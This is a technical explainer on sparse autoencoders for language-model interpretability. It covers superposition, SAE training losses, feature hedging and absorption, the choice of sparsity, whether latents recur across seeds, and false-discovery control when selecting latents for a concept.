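# Separating concept signals from noise in the sparse autoencoder features of language models

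## What a sparse autoencoder computes and what counts as noise

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of another network, usually a large language model, to break that activity into parts a person can name. SAEs are used in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a model computes its output. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026) traces the method to sparse coding, which neuroscientists used in the 1990s to decompose natural images into small sets of basic patterns. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) applied SAEs to a one-layer language model. According to Anthropic's summary, the method split a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 units.

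Each such unit is called a latent. Researchers label it with a short description of what it responds to, such as "Arabic text", but many of these labels are unreliable. Researchers describe this problem as separating signal from noise, but they use "noise" to mean at least six different things, and fixing one may not fix the others.

### Activations and superposition

A language model first cuts a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it keeps a long list of numbers, the activation vector, and revises that list layer by layer. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each layer has two parts: an attention module, which carries information from one token to another, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the information at each token separately. Both add their output to the vector and leave the old content in place. Researchers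 call this running sum the residual stream. If one leaves out a rescaling step, the vector after layer k is

hₖ = h₀ + (attention₁ + MLP₁) + … + (attentionₖ + MLPₖ)

where h₀ encodes the bare token. In Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google that many SAE studies use, the vector has 2,304 entries.

Reading those entries one at a time reveals little, because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Most researchers therefore look for directions in the space of activations. Under the linear representation hypothesis, a concept corresponds to a direction, and the dot product of the activation with that direction measures how strongly the concept is present. Barez and colleagues distinguish a weak version, in which some concepts work this way, from a strong version, in which all do. Classifiers and experiments that add directions to a running model provide decent support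 for the weak version. The strong version has known counterexamples, such as features that the model spreads over several dimensions.

A space of 2,304 dimensions has room for only 2,304 directions at right angles to one another, which seems too few for everything a language model can tell apart. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) proposed that networks represent more features by using directions that are only almost at right angles, an arrangement called superposition. The number of such directions grows exponentially with the dimension. Because the directions overlap slightly, one active feature looks like slight activity in others. This effect, called interference, stays small as long as few features are active at once.

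Elhage and colleagues demonstrated superposition in small networks trained on synthetic data, but it remains a hypothesis for large language models. Neurons with several meanings can arise without superposition, as Barez and colleagues point out, and methods like SAEs can find interpretable directions even when there is no superposition. So a list of sensible-looking latents is not in itself evidence that the model stores its concepts in superposition.

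### Two directions that overlap

False readings can arise when feature directions overlap. Suppose the model has two true features, meaning directions it uses, each of length 1 and with a cosine of 0.3 between them. A text contains the first at strength 1 and doesn't contain the second. The activation then equals the first direction, so its dot product with the second is 0.3. Using that dot product to measure the second concept gives a reading of 0.3, even though the concept is absent.

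Setting every reading below a threshold to zero removes some false readings, but it can also remove real ones, and it doesn't correct the readings it keeps. A threshold of 0.4 removes the false reading of 0.3, but it also gives zero for a text that contains only the second feature, at a real strength of 0.35. A threshold of 0.32 would separate these two texts, but if the first feature rises to strength 1.5, the false reading rises to 0.45, above both thresholds. When the first feature has strength 1 and the second has strength 0.15, the reading is also 0.45, three times the second feature's true strength.

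*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) divides such cases into two kinds. If only one of the two features is ever active at a time, the model only has to distinguish a high reading (1) from a low one (0.3), which is easy. If both can be active together, the model has to treat readings of 1 and 1.3 as the same and 0.3 as different, which is harder. In toy models, networks tend to avoid overlap between features that can be active together.

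With only two feature directions, projecting onto a line perpendicular to the first, in the plane they span, works better than the plain dot product because it picks up the second feature without interference from the first. If a third feature lies in the same plane, no line in that plane is perpendicular to both of the others. A model in superposition has this problem, which is why some thresholding is unavoidable.

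Overlap between feature directions is not always harmful. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) counts any non-zero dot product between two directions as interference, and treats positive ones as more likely to cause false readings. But the harm also depends on which features occur together, and *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction* (2026) criticizes researchers for measuring interference almost exclusively from the directions. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained small autoencoders to compress lists of words from Wikipedia text, using a 10,000-word vocabulary, so that they knew every true feature in advance. Words that occur together ended up with overlapping directions. This overlap helped because "December", when present, contributed to the reconstruction of "Christmas", which was usually correct. The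 same overlap causes an error on a page about December tax deadlines, so whether interference is noise depends partly on the text.

### The encoder, the decoder and the loss

An SAE tries to undo the mixing. It takes an activation vector x and computes

z = ReLU(Wx + b)

x̂ = Dz + c

The first line is the encoder. W is a matrix of weights, b is a list of offsets, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The result z has one entry per latent, and there are many more latents than entries in x. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) used 73,728 latents for Gemma-2-2B, or 32 for each dimension of x. The second line is the decoder. Each column of D is a direction in the model's activation space, and the reconstruction x̂ is the sum of these directions, each multiplied by its latent's activation, plus a constant c. A latent therefore has both a rule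 for when it fires and a direction it contributes when it does, and the two need not match.

Training adjusts W, b, D and c to make the following quantity small on average over a large body of text:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₘ)

The first term is the squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction. The second penalizes every active latent, with a strength set by λ. Since this penalty falls whenever latent activations shrink, training could lower it without reducing the number of active latents, by making every z tiny and every column of D long. Developers prevent this by fixing the columns at length 1. The penalty still causes some shrinkage, because it lowers a latent's activation even when the latent's concept is clearly present.

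Other designs replace the penalty. A TopK SAE keeps the k largest entries of z for each token and sets the rest to zero. A JumpReLU SAE, proposed in *Jumping Ahead* (2024), gives every latent its own learned threshold. The code in that paper applies the same rule as the toy example, keeping a value if it exceeds the threshold and otherwise writing zero. An ordinary ReLU with an offset of −0.4 would also set the false 0.3 to zero, but it would subtract 0.4 from every reading it kept, so a true 1.0 would become 0.6. JumpReLU leaves it at 1.0. *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words* (2025) reports that the threshold reduces false positives with little loss of important activations. In the toy example, the threshold does remove one such activation, the 0.35.

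The loss has no term for meaning. Researchers label the latents after training, usually with another language model. *Position* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. Researchers show this model some texts that strongly activate a latent and some that don't, and ask what the first group has in common.

Three numbers commonly describe how well training went. L0 is the average number of latents active on one token. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, a suite of tests for SAEs, give 20 to 200 as the usual range. Korznikov and colleagues went from 80 to 320, which is still under half of one per cent of their latents. Reconstruction error is the average of ‖x − x̂‖². Its size means little without knowing how much the activations vary in the first place, so researchers prefer explained variance:

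explained variance = 1 − (average of ‖x − x̂‖²) / (average of ‖x − x̄‖²)

Here x̄ is the mean activation. If the average squared distance is 100 between activations and their mean, and 20 between activations and the SAE's reconstructions, explained variance is 0.8. *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses a slightly different definition, with the variance of the error in the numerator, so an SAE whose reconstructions were all off by the same vector would score a perfect 1.

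A related measure, loss recovered, tests how well the model predicts the next token when the reconstruction replaces the original activation. A score of 0 means the loss is the same as when the activation is replaced with zeros, and 1 means it is the same as in the unmodified model. The score can make a reconstruction look better than it is. If the model's prediction loss is 2.0 normally, 10.0 with zeros and 2.4 with the reconstruction, the score is 0.95, although 2.4 might be the loss of a noticeably weaker model.

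An SAE can score well on all of these metrics and still have a useless dictionary. In the extreme case described by Karvonen and colleagues, an SAE of unlimited width could store a separate latent for every activation, reconstruct perfectly with an L0 of 1, and explain nothing. An SAE can also miss a concept that is present in the model, because no latent captures what the reconstruction leaves out.

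### Finding candidates with a contrast set

Someone who wants the latents for a particular concept does not read 73,728 labels. The usual shortcut is a contrast set, two groups of texts of which one has the concept and the other does not. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, follow the standard procedure for the concept of reasoning. They run both groups through the model and the SAE, take each latent's highest activation anywhere in each text, and compare the two sets of maxima. Their main yardstick is Cohen's d:

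d = (mean of group 1 − mean of group 2) / pooled standard deviation

For groups of equal size, the pooled standard deviation is the square root of the average of the two variances. By convention, a d of 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. Ma and colleagues rank all latents by d and keep the top 100 as candidates.

Suppose a latent has activation 5 on the word "wait" and 0 on everything else, and the word occurs in 60 of 100 reasoning texts and 10 of 100 other texts. The means are 3.0 and 0.5, the standard deviations are about 2.5 and 1.5, and the pooled standard deviation is about 2.0, so d is about 1.2. By the convention this is a large effect, even though the latent detects only one word.

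Ma and colleagues also ranked latents by how well they distinguish the two groups and by how much more often they fire in one than in the other. The results were consistent, so the ranking is robust to the choice of formula. This consistency doesn't solve the problem with "wait", because all three measures are computed on the same texts.

Ma and colleagues choose the maximum because it depends less on text length than other summaries do. This is true compared with a sum over tokens, but a longer text still offers more chances for a stray high value. If a latent fires at random on one token in a thousand, it will fire at least once in about 39% of 500-token texts and about 5% of 50-token texts. Worked-out reasoning tends to be longer than a direct answer, so a careful contrast set matches the groups for length.

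### Predicting, representing, using

Whether a high d is enough evidence depends on which of three claims one is making about the latent, and the field's vocabulary makes these claims easy to confuse. Peng and colleagues call the activation of a single unit a feature, whatever it means. For Barez and colleagues, a feature must both predict a concept and causally affect the model's behaviour. "We found a sentiment feature" is therefore a much weaker claim under the first definition than under the second.

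The weakest claim is that a latent predicts a concept, meaning that its activation gives information about whether the concept is in the text. Successful prediction on new texts from the same source as the contrast set is enough to establish this claim.

A latent represents a concept if it responds to the concept itself, even when the things that usually accompany the concept are absent. *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses classifiers that seemed to read truth off a model's activations but did poorly on negated statements, probably because they had learned something that correlates with truth in the training texts. A successful classifier still shows that the activations carry correlated information, and the paper warns against dismissing every correlation as spurious. For example, cells in the visual cortex respond directly to patterns on the retina, and the brain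 treats that response as information about objects.

A further claim is that the model uses the latent, so that changing its activation changes the output in the way the label implies. Prediction does not establish this. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) found that a classifier could reliably recover linguistic properties from models that had no way of using them for their task. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) removed properties from the activations, measured the effect on the model's predictions, and found that a property could be easy to recover without being used. To support the claim, Barez and colleagues ask for three things: switching the latent off should remove the behaviour, switching on that latent alone should produce it, and nothing else should change.

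The last of these is hard to achieve when directions overlap. In the toy example, adding one unit of the second direction raises the reading of the first by 0.3. *Superposition Without Interference?* (2026) describes this spillover as inevitable unless the directions are at right angles. An intervention meant to test one latent can therefore change the output through a neighbouring latent.

### Six kinds of noise

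*Denoising Concept Vectors with Sparse Autoencoders for Improved Language Model Steering* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) treats irrelevant variation in the contrast set as noise. If favourable reviews in a collection are about books more often than hostile ones, latents for books will separate the groups. Some latents with no systematic connection to anything will also separate them, because among tens of thousands a few differ by chance. The false discovery rate measures the share of selected latents that differ only by chance. This sort of noise threatens the claim of prediction, and through it the other two, because the difference fails to reappear in a new sample. Zhao and colleagues rank the latents and treat all those below a cut-off as noisy, though they concede that some of these carry part of the concept.

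A latent can also fire on text that its label doesn't cover. This can happen because of interference or because the label is too narrow. For example, a latent labeled "street protests" that also fires on petitions and boycotts may be a good latent for dissent. In that case the prediction is poorer than it should be, but the more doubtful claim is that the latent represents what its label describes. A new label may fix this.

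A latent can also fail to fire when its label applies, which causes different problems. A threshold can remove weak but real activations, like the 0.35 above, or a more specific latent can fire instead in some cases, which is known as feature absorption. The latent may still be right whenever it fires, so a person looking for examples of the concept loses little, but a monitor that treats inactivity as proof that the concept is absent will miss cases. Missed cases also make it harder to test whether the model uses a concept. Switching off a latent that covers only part of the concept leaves the rest in the model, so if the output doesn't change, researchers may wrongly conclude that the model didn't need the concept.

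Labelling the "wait" latent as reasoning mistakes a lexical cue for the concept, an error Ma and colleagues suspect in many latents with that label. Such a latent can still predict reasoning reliably, and perhaps very well, at least on texts from the same source, but it does not represent reasoning. Steering with it can mislead the analyst further, because a model pushed towards saying "wait" produces text that looks more reflective, which is easy to take for proof that the latent drives reflection.

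Other latents are artefacts of SAE training. The loss rewards any set of directions that reconstructs activations with few active latents, and a large dictionary will contain duplicates, latents that never fire, and directions that depend more on the random starting values than on the model. Korznikov and colleagues found that SAEs with partly random, frozen weights score close to fully trained ones on the standard tests. In an update to the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic researchers acknowledged that they kept finding interpretable features without clear evidence that these were the "true features". An artefact may well predict a concept, and pushing activations along it may change the output, because even a random direction overlaps with many true ones. But if a latent is an artefact, that undermines the claim that the model itself represents the concept with that direction, and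 therefore any claim that the model uses the latent in its computation.

The sixth kind is instability under small changes of input. Thresholds make this almost inevitable. With a cut-off at 0.4, a value of 0.41 is kept in full and a value of 0.39 becomes zero, and under TopK a latent can drop out because another one rose. Latents should change when a rewording changes the meaning, so a change is noise only if the concept is still present in the same way, as when paraphrasing a reasoning text turns off a supposed reasoning latent. A contrast set whose texts all share one style will not reveal this instability. The latent may predict the concept only in that style, so the result gives little support for the claim that it represents the concept.

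## Choosing an autoencoder and checking that its latents recur

Some noisy latents result from choices developers make before training an SAE, above all how many latents it has and how many can be active at once. Anyone who downloads a pretrained SAE inherits these choices.

### Too few latents

If an SAE has fewer latents than the model has features, some features get no latent of their own. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) show in *Feature Hedging* that training mixes these features into the latents of related features, which they call feature hedging. Ideally, the SAE would leave out the features without latents.

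Their simplest case has one latent and two features at right angles, each of strength 1. The second feature occurs only when the first does, as "poodle" occurs only with "dog". In one version, 30% of activations contain the first feature alone, 10% contain both, and the rest contain neither. The encoder and decoder share a single direction of length 1.

Suppose the latent points exactly along the first feature. It makes no error when that feature is alone and a squared error of 1 when both are present, because it misses the second. The average error is 0.1 × 1 = 0.10. If the latent tilts 17 degrees towards the second feature, the error rises from 0 to about 0.09 when the first feature is alone, but falls from 1 to about 0.44 when both are present. The average is now about 0.07, so training tilts the latent, although it then matches neither feature. For small tilts, the error when both features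 are present falls in proportion to the angle, while the error when the first is alone rises only with the angle's square, so some tilt always lowers the average error.

A stronger sparsity penalty doesn't help here. The second feature never occurs without the first, so tilting the latent toward it doesn't make the latent fire more often. If the two features tend to exclude each other, the latent gains a negative component along the second, which a stronger penalty also doesn't remove. A stronger penalty did help in a toy model where the features were only weakly and positively correlated.

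To look for hedging in a real language model, Chanin and colleagues added 64 latents to trained SAEs for Gemma-2-2B and continued training. If an old latent had been carrying part of a feature that now had its own latent, its decoder direction should shift along the new latent's direction. They subtracted the shift along random directions as a baseline. Hedging fell steeply as the SAEs got wider, but it did not reach zero even at 65,536 latents. In a separate case study, they added one latent, which learned to respond to stylesheet code in web pages. The old latent whose decoder direction shifted most along the new one responded to "rel", an HTML attribute used to link a page to its stylesheet.

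### Too many latents

A wider SAE hedges less but shows more feature absorption, in which a specific latent fires in place of a general one. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, give the example of the word "short". One would expect an SAE to represent it with two latents, one for "starts with S" and one for "short".

Suppose the two features are at right angles and each has strength 1. Two latents with activation 1 add 2λ to the loss through the sparsity penalty. One latent pointing halfway between the features can produce the same reconstruction with an activation of √2, which adds only 1.41λ. The loss is therefore lower if the "short" latent also includes the S direction and the more general "starts with S" latent stays off for this word. The general latent then has an exception that nobody would guess from its label.

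The same thing happened in an SAE from Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's public collection for the Gemma 2 models. One latent detected words starting with S fairly well, with an F1 score (a combined measure of false alarms and misses) of 0.81, but it did not fire on "short", where a latent for that word fired instead. The "short" latent's decoder direction had a cosine of 0.12 with the direction a trained classifier used for the letter S, about a fifth of the general latent's. But the "short" latent was about five times as active, so it contributed a similar amount of the S direction. Switching it off had by far the largest effect of any latent on the model's ability to name the first letter. After Chanin and colleagues removed the S direction from this latent, switching it off had no significant effect. They found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of public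 ones.

Matryoshka SAEs are designed to prevent absorption by nesting groups of latents. The first few hundred latents must reconstruct the activation on their own, then the first few thousand, and so on. A general latent with exceptions would hurt reconstruction in the small groups, which have no specific latents to fill the gap. But each small group is in effect a narrow SAE, so it hedges. To counter this, the hedging study gives the smaller groups less weight in the loss. On Gemma-2-2B, giving each group 0.75 times the weight of the next larger one beat both the ordinary and the Matryoshka design on several tests. One test of removing spurious correlations favoured higher weights, which the researchers could not fully explain.

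### The number of active latents

Developers usually treat the choice of L0 as a trade-off between a sparser description (lower L0) and a better reconstruction (higher L0). Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) argue in *Sparse but Wrong* that L0 has a correct value, which is the average number of true features active at once.

In their small toy model, five features are each active on 40% of inputs, so the true L0, the average number of features active per input, is 2. Feature 0 tends to occur with each of the other four, which are otherwise unrelated. They used BatchTopK SAEs, which keep the largest activations across a whole batch of inputs, so L0 can be a fraction. With an L0 of 2, the SAE recovered all five features. With an L0 of 1.8, training moved the SAE away from the correct solution even though they had started it there, and the latents for features 1 to 4 each took on some of feature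 0. This mixing helps reconstruction because the lower L0 forces the SAE to leave out a latent it needs on some inputs. When it leaves out the latent for feature 0, the mixed latents still supply part of the missing direction.

When feature 0 tended not to occur with the other features, their latents took on a small negative component of it. This case is more worrying for language, where most concepts are unrelated. A latent for French poetry could contain a small negative component of Harry Potter, and steering with it would then push the model in a direction that may not correspond to any concept.

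A larger toy model had 50 features and a true L0 of 11. An SAE trained with an L0 of 5 had a mean squared error of 2.73, while an SAE with exactly the right directions and the same L0 had an error of 4.88. Someone choosing between them from the standard plot of reconstruction against sparsity would therefore pick the wrong dictionary. Training with an L0 of 18 also produced latents that mixed features, but it left many latents correct, whereas an L0 of 5 damaged all of them. Starting with L0 too high and lowering it to 11 during training worked, but starting too low and raising it did not fully repair the damage.

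Nobody knows the true L0 of a real language model, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose a proxy, the average absolute cosine between pairs of decoder directions. Latents that have absorbed parts of the same features resemble one another, so this average should be lowest near the right L0, as it was in the toy model. In SAEs with 32,768 latents for Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, the average rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200. Classifiers that used only a few latents also did best around that value. Many SAEs on Neuronpedia, a public catalogue, have an L0 below 100.

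That is a good reason to distrust a very sparse SAE, but an L0 of 200 isn't a general rule. The curve for Gemma-2-2B was nearly flat over a wide range, and the paper recommends the proxy mainly for ruling out L0 values that are clearly too low. At an L0 of 750, some latents seemed to become cleaner while others became more mixed, so a single L0 may not suit every latent. The absorption study found the cleanest first-letter latents at an L0 of about 25 to 50 in the earlier layers of Gemma-2-2B and 50 to 100 in the later ones, though it warns against treating these ranges as optimal.

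The proxy also counts every overlap between directions as a symptom of mixing. In the experiments by Prieto and colleagues, overlap between words that occur together was part of how the network stored them. *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction* therefore measures something else, called effective interference:

interference between latents i and j = cosine × share of tokens on which both are active × average product of their activations on those tokens

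Two pairs of latents can have the same cosine but different interference. With a cosine of 0.3, a pair that is active together on 10% of tokens, with an average product of 1, has an interference of 0.03, while a pair that is never active together has none. The average cosine counts both pairs equally. A third pair with the same cosine that is active together on only one token in a thousand, but with an average product of 100, also has an interference of 0.03, so it helps to report the cosine, the frequency of joint activation and the average product separately. Positive interference means that the two contributions reinforce each other in the reconstruction, but whether this improves the reconstruction depends on the activation being reconstructed.

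### Remedies in training

Some developers change the training to address duplicate latents, as Pan, Wang and Lei do in *Beyond Sparsity*. They report that only 85% of latents in a standard TopK SAE are unique. In their example, an SAE has two latents for words ending in "ing", with nearly identical interpretability scores. Duplicates use up latents that could represent other features, and they inflate the average score because one easy concept counts twice.

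Their remedy is dropout, which sets randomly chosen entries of the input to zero. The SAE must reconstruct the original activation from the damaged copy as well as from the intact one:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + α · (auxiliary term) + β‖x − x̂′‖²

Here x̂ is the reconstruction from the intact activation, x̂′ is the one from the damaged copy, and α and β are weights. A latent that depends on a few entries of x becomes unreliable when dropout removes them, so training should favour directions that many entries support. The reason this should also discourage duplicates is less obvious.

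Pan and colleagues tested the method on two small models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-160M. They report that the latents covered more of a reference bank of directions and had more varied explanations, and that reconstruction improved with no loss in interpretability scores. They plot these gains as curves in their poster but don't give the share of unique latents after denoising, so it can't be compared with the 85%. More variety also doesn't make each latent more accurate, since hedged latents can be varied too.

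*Aligned Training* (2026) targets latents whose encoder and decoder directions don't match. In all the modern SAE designs it examined, the dot product of the two directions was close to 1 for many latents and close to 0 for a substantial minority, which tended to be uninterpretable. The method forces this product to equal 1 for every latent. The paper reports that SAEs trained this way have almost no latents that never fire, and that they agree better across different random starting weights.

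The constraint still allows absorption. In the "short" example, the general latent's decoder points along "starts with S", and its encoder subtracts some of the "short" direction so that the latent stays off for that word. Because the two directions are orthogonal, the subtraction leaves the dot product of the encoder and decoder at 1.

Marks, Paren and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Neural Network Interpretability with Feature-Aligned Sparse Autoencoders*, train several SAEs at once and penalize differences between their latents. For each latent in one SAE, they find the largest cosine similarity with any latent in another, then average these values. The penalty grows as the average falls below 1. They also restart an SAE if too many of its latents are inactive early in training.

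They tested the idea behind this on synthetic data with 512 known features in 256 dimensions. Across two ordinary SAEs, the more closely a latent resembled one in the other SAE, the more closely it tended to resemble a true feature, with a correlation of 0.625. (How well SAEs recover true features in synthetic data is a larger question, for the section on checking the scores.)

The results on GPT-2 Small were mixed. With 6 active latents, the method reduced reconstruction error from 0.00160 to 0.00132, or 17.5%. Marks and colleagues give 21.21% because they divide by the new error instead of the old one. With 30 active latents, the error rose by about 9%. Inserting either kind of SAE raised the model's prediction loss from 3.12 to about 10, so neither kind preserved much of what the model does. These SAEs would still score about 0.95 by the loss-recovered formula, because replacing the layer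 with zeros gave a loss of 132.

Training SAEs to agree also means that their agreement is no longer independent evidence that a latent is real. A test of recurrence therefore needs SAEs that had no influence on one another.

### Matching latents from different runs

A number called the seed determines an SAE's random starting weights. If a latent reflects something in the model, it should reappear when a developer retrains the SAE with another seed. Latents have no natural order, so latent 500 in one run may correspond to latent 20,000 in the next, and the comparison has to begin by matching latents across runs.

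Pairing each latent with its nearest neighbour can match several latents to the same partner. The Hungarian algorithm finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity. Suppose latent A1 has a cosine similarity of 0.90 with B1 and 0.80 with B2, and A2 has 0.85 with B1 and 0.10 with B2. Pairing A1 with B1 first leaves A2 with B2, for a total of 1.00. The algorithm pairs A1 with B2 and A2 with B1, for a total of 1.65.

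*Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) runs the algorithm once on the encoder directions and once on the decoder directions. The paper calls a latent shared if both runs match it to the same partner, with a cosine of at least 0.7 each time. Random directions in hundreds of dimensions have cosines near zero, so 0.7 is far above chance. But it allows an angle of about 45 degrees, and two latents that far apart may not fire on the same texts.

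Two TopK SAEs with 32,768 latents, trained on one layer of Pythia-160M with the same 8 billion tokens in the same order but different seeds, shared only 42% of their latents. SAEs with about 131,000 latents on the larger Llama 3 8B shared 30%. Among nine SAEs for Pythia-160M, an average of about 35% of each SAE's latents had no match in any of the other eight. The unmatched share fell slowly with each added SAE, and the best-fitting curve levelled off above zero.

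The share depended on the training choices. ReLU SAEs with a sparsity penalty agreed more between seeds than TopK SAEs, and longer training increased agreement. Agreement fell with more latents in total and with more latents active per input (a higher L0). The L0 result conflicts with the advice to avoid a low L0, because a developer who chose L0 by agreement between seeds would tend to choose a small value, and in the toy models every latent is wrong when L0 is small.

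Agreement between SAEs in a public collection can also mislead. Paulo and Belrose learned from the Google DeepMind team that every SAE in Gemma Scope started from the same seed, which may explain some of the similarity between latents in different SAEs.

The amount of training data also matters. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens and matched each one to an SAE of the same design trained on 500 million, using the same criterion of 0.7. The table gives the percentage of latents that met this criterion.

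| Model and SAE type | 5M tokens | 25M tokens | 50M tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, BatchTopK | 2.2 | 16.9 | 28.9 |
| Gemma-2-2B, ReLU | 28.4 | 41.1 | 47.3 |
| Qwen3-8B, BatchTopK | 1.1 | 8.8 | 18.2 |
| Qwen3-8B, ReLU | 18.6 | 25.2 | 29.5 |
| Pythia-160M, BatchTopK | 1.7 | 8.4 | 14.9 |
| Pythia-160M, ReLU | 23.5 | 29.1 | 32.2 |

Reconstruction barely improved with more training data. For the BatchTopK SAEs on Gemma-2-2B, loss recovered was on average only 0.007 lower after 5 million tokens than after 500 million. An SAE can therefore score close to its final loss recovered while nearly all its latents would still change with more data.

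The percentage of latents that count as recurring depends heavily on the cosine cut-off. For the Qwen3-8B BatchTopK SAE trained on 50 million tokens, 73% of latents met a cut-off of 0.3, 49% met 0.5 and 18% met 0.7. Dropping the cosine requirement makes a match nearly meaningless. In one example, the encoder and decoder both paired a latent for the word "average" with a latent for mathematical formatting, at a cosine below 0.2.

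Ghosh and colleagues compare small runs with a large one, but not two large runs with different seeds, so the table doesn't show how much agreement is possible. The runs may also have shared their starting weights. Two of the three matched pairs they print have the same index number in both SAEs, which would be very unlikely if the starting weights were independent. If the runs did share starting weights, the figures may overstate how well latents recur across seeds.

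### What recurrence can and cannot filter out

Changing the seed changes only the starting weights, so comparing seeds exposes latents that depend on those weights but misses errors, such as hedging, that the loss produces from any starting point. The toy SAE with an L0 of 1.8 started from the correct solution and still moved to mixed latents, and the mixture followed the correlations in the data. Two SAEs trained on the same data with the same L0 should therefore make similar mistakes, and their mixed latents would pass the filter.

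In synthetic data, Marks and colleagues found a cluster of latents that were very similar across SAEs but resembled no true feature. The cluster contained about 15 of each SAE's 512 latents in some runs and about 5 in others. These latents were rarely active, so discarding latents that almost never fire would remove many of them, but it would also remove any latents for rare concepts.

The SAE's design can also make latents recur. In an SAE that encodes and decodes with the same unit vectors and has no offsets, suppose two latents with a cosine of 0.3 are active together, with activations z₁ and z₂. The encoder's reading for the first is z₁ + 0.3z₂, which is too high, so training pushes latents that are often active together towards right angles. An offset of −0.3 would correct the reading whenever z₂ is close to 1, so an SAE with offsets can keep the overlap. In experiments on Pythia-160M,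 *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction* found that more constrained designs reduced overlap among latents active together, while freer ones kept some of it. Directions that recur within one design may partly reflect its constraints, so agreement between different designs is stronger evidence. Cosine matching also ignores offsets, so it will match two latents that have identical directions but fire on different texts because their offsets differ.

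A latent that fails to recur may still represent a real concept. In the nine-SAE experiment, the latents that fired least often had no match in any other run, though many unmatched latents fired more often than shared ones. Some latents may fail to recur because their concepts are rare. A concept that occurs once in a million tokens appears about five times in a training run of 5 million tokens and 500 times in a run of 500 million, so a short run may never give it a stable latent.

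Some unmatched latents also have good labels. Paulo and Belrose scored each label by how well it separated texts that activated the latent from texts that did not. Labels for shared latents scored higher on average. But the label for one unmatched latent, for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, scored 0.865, against an overall average of 0.72. The closest latent in the other run had a cosine similarity to it of about 0.10.

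Two SAEs can also represent the same subspace with different directions. If one uses two perpendicular directions and the other uses the same pair rotated by 50 degrees within their plane, each matched pair has a cosine of 0.64 and fails the test, although both SAEs cover the same plane. According to Ghosh and colleagues, Gerasimov and colleagues (2026) found something similar on a larger scale. The latents that changed with the seed contributed little to reconstruction or prediction and lay in small subspaces that did recur. For such latents, it makes more sense to study the subspace than to look for the correct direction within it.

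An analyst can therefore prioritize latents that match across independent seeds, but should not discard a latent only because it has no match. Retraining with a different L0, width or text collection tests for errors that persist when only the seed changes. Even if that takes too much compute, both matched and unmatched latents still have to predict their concepts on new texts.

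## Selecting latents for a concept and limiting false discoveries

An analyst who tests all 32,768 latents of an SAE for differences between two groups of texts will find some differences that are due to chance. If the analyst splits 200 film reviews into two equal groups at random, no latent has a real connection to the split, but a test with a p-value cut-off of 0.01 still flags each latent with a probability of 0.01. On average, it would flag about 328 latents (0.01 × 32,768). The actual number would be somewhat lower, because latents that never fire on these reviews can't show a difference. Correlations between latents don't change the average, but they make the count less predictable, because latents that fire together tend to be flagged together.

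Ranking latents by effect size can also produce false discoveries. With 100 texts in each group, the Cohen's d of a latent with no real difference varies around zero with a standard deviation of about √(1/100 + 1/100), or 0.14. If these chance values follow a bell curve, the largest among 32,768 latents will be around 0.57 and the hundredth largest around 0.39. An analyst who keeps the top 100, as Ma and colleagues did for reasoning, could fill the list even if the texts had been split at random. With 1,000 texts in each group, the two values shrink to about 0.18 and 0.12, but a test at the 0.01 significance level still flags about 328 latents by chance.

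The strictest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the cut-off by the number of tests. The cut-off here becomes 0.01 / 32,768, or about three in ten million, which makes even one false positive unlikely but also misses many real associations. Researchers looking for candidate latents can usually tolerate a few false positives, so it makes more sense to control the false discovery rate, the expected share of selected latents that have no real association with the concept.

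The standard way to do this is the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest k for which

k-th smallest p-value ≤ q × k / m

where q is the target rate and m is the number of tests. The analyst then selects the k latents with the smallest p-values. With q = 0.1 and k = 500, the limit is 0.1 × 500 / 32,768, or about 0.0015. Chance alone would put about 50 of the 32,768 p-values below that limit, which is 10% of the 500 selected. The usual proof assumes that the tests are independent or positively dependent in a particular sense. SAE latents may violate this, since absorption makes some latents turn off when others turn on.

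Benjamini-Hochberg also tests each latent on its own. If favourable reviews contain more exclamation marks, a latent for exclamation marks will pass the test, even if it adds nothing to what the latents for praise already predict. Testing what a latent adds to the others requires a different method.

### Building fake latents for comparison

Model-X knockoffs test each latent against an artificial copy of itself. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) applied this method from statistics to SAE latents. The method first generates a fake column of activations, called a knockoff, for every latent. It generates the knockoffs from the activations alone, so they contain no information about the labels beyond what the originals contain. Each knockoff must have the same correlations with the other latents as its original. More precisely, swapping any set of originals with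 their knockoffs must leave the joint distribution of all the columns unchanged.

Enkhbayar generates them as if the activations followed a multidimensional bell curve, or Gaussian. If X is the table of activations, centred on zero, and Σ is its covariance matrix, the knockoffs are

X̃ = X(I − Σ⁻¹S) + random noise with covariance 2S − SΣ⁻¹S

where S is a diagonal matrix with the same number s in every diagonal entry. The formula gives the knockoffs the covariance matrix Σ, like the originals. It also makes the covariance between a latent and its own knockoff equal to the latent's variance minus s, so a larger s makes the two easier to tell apart.

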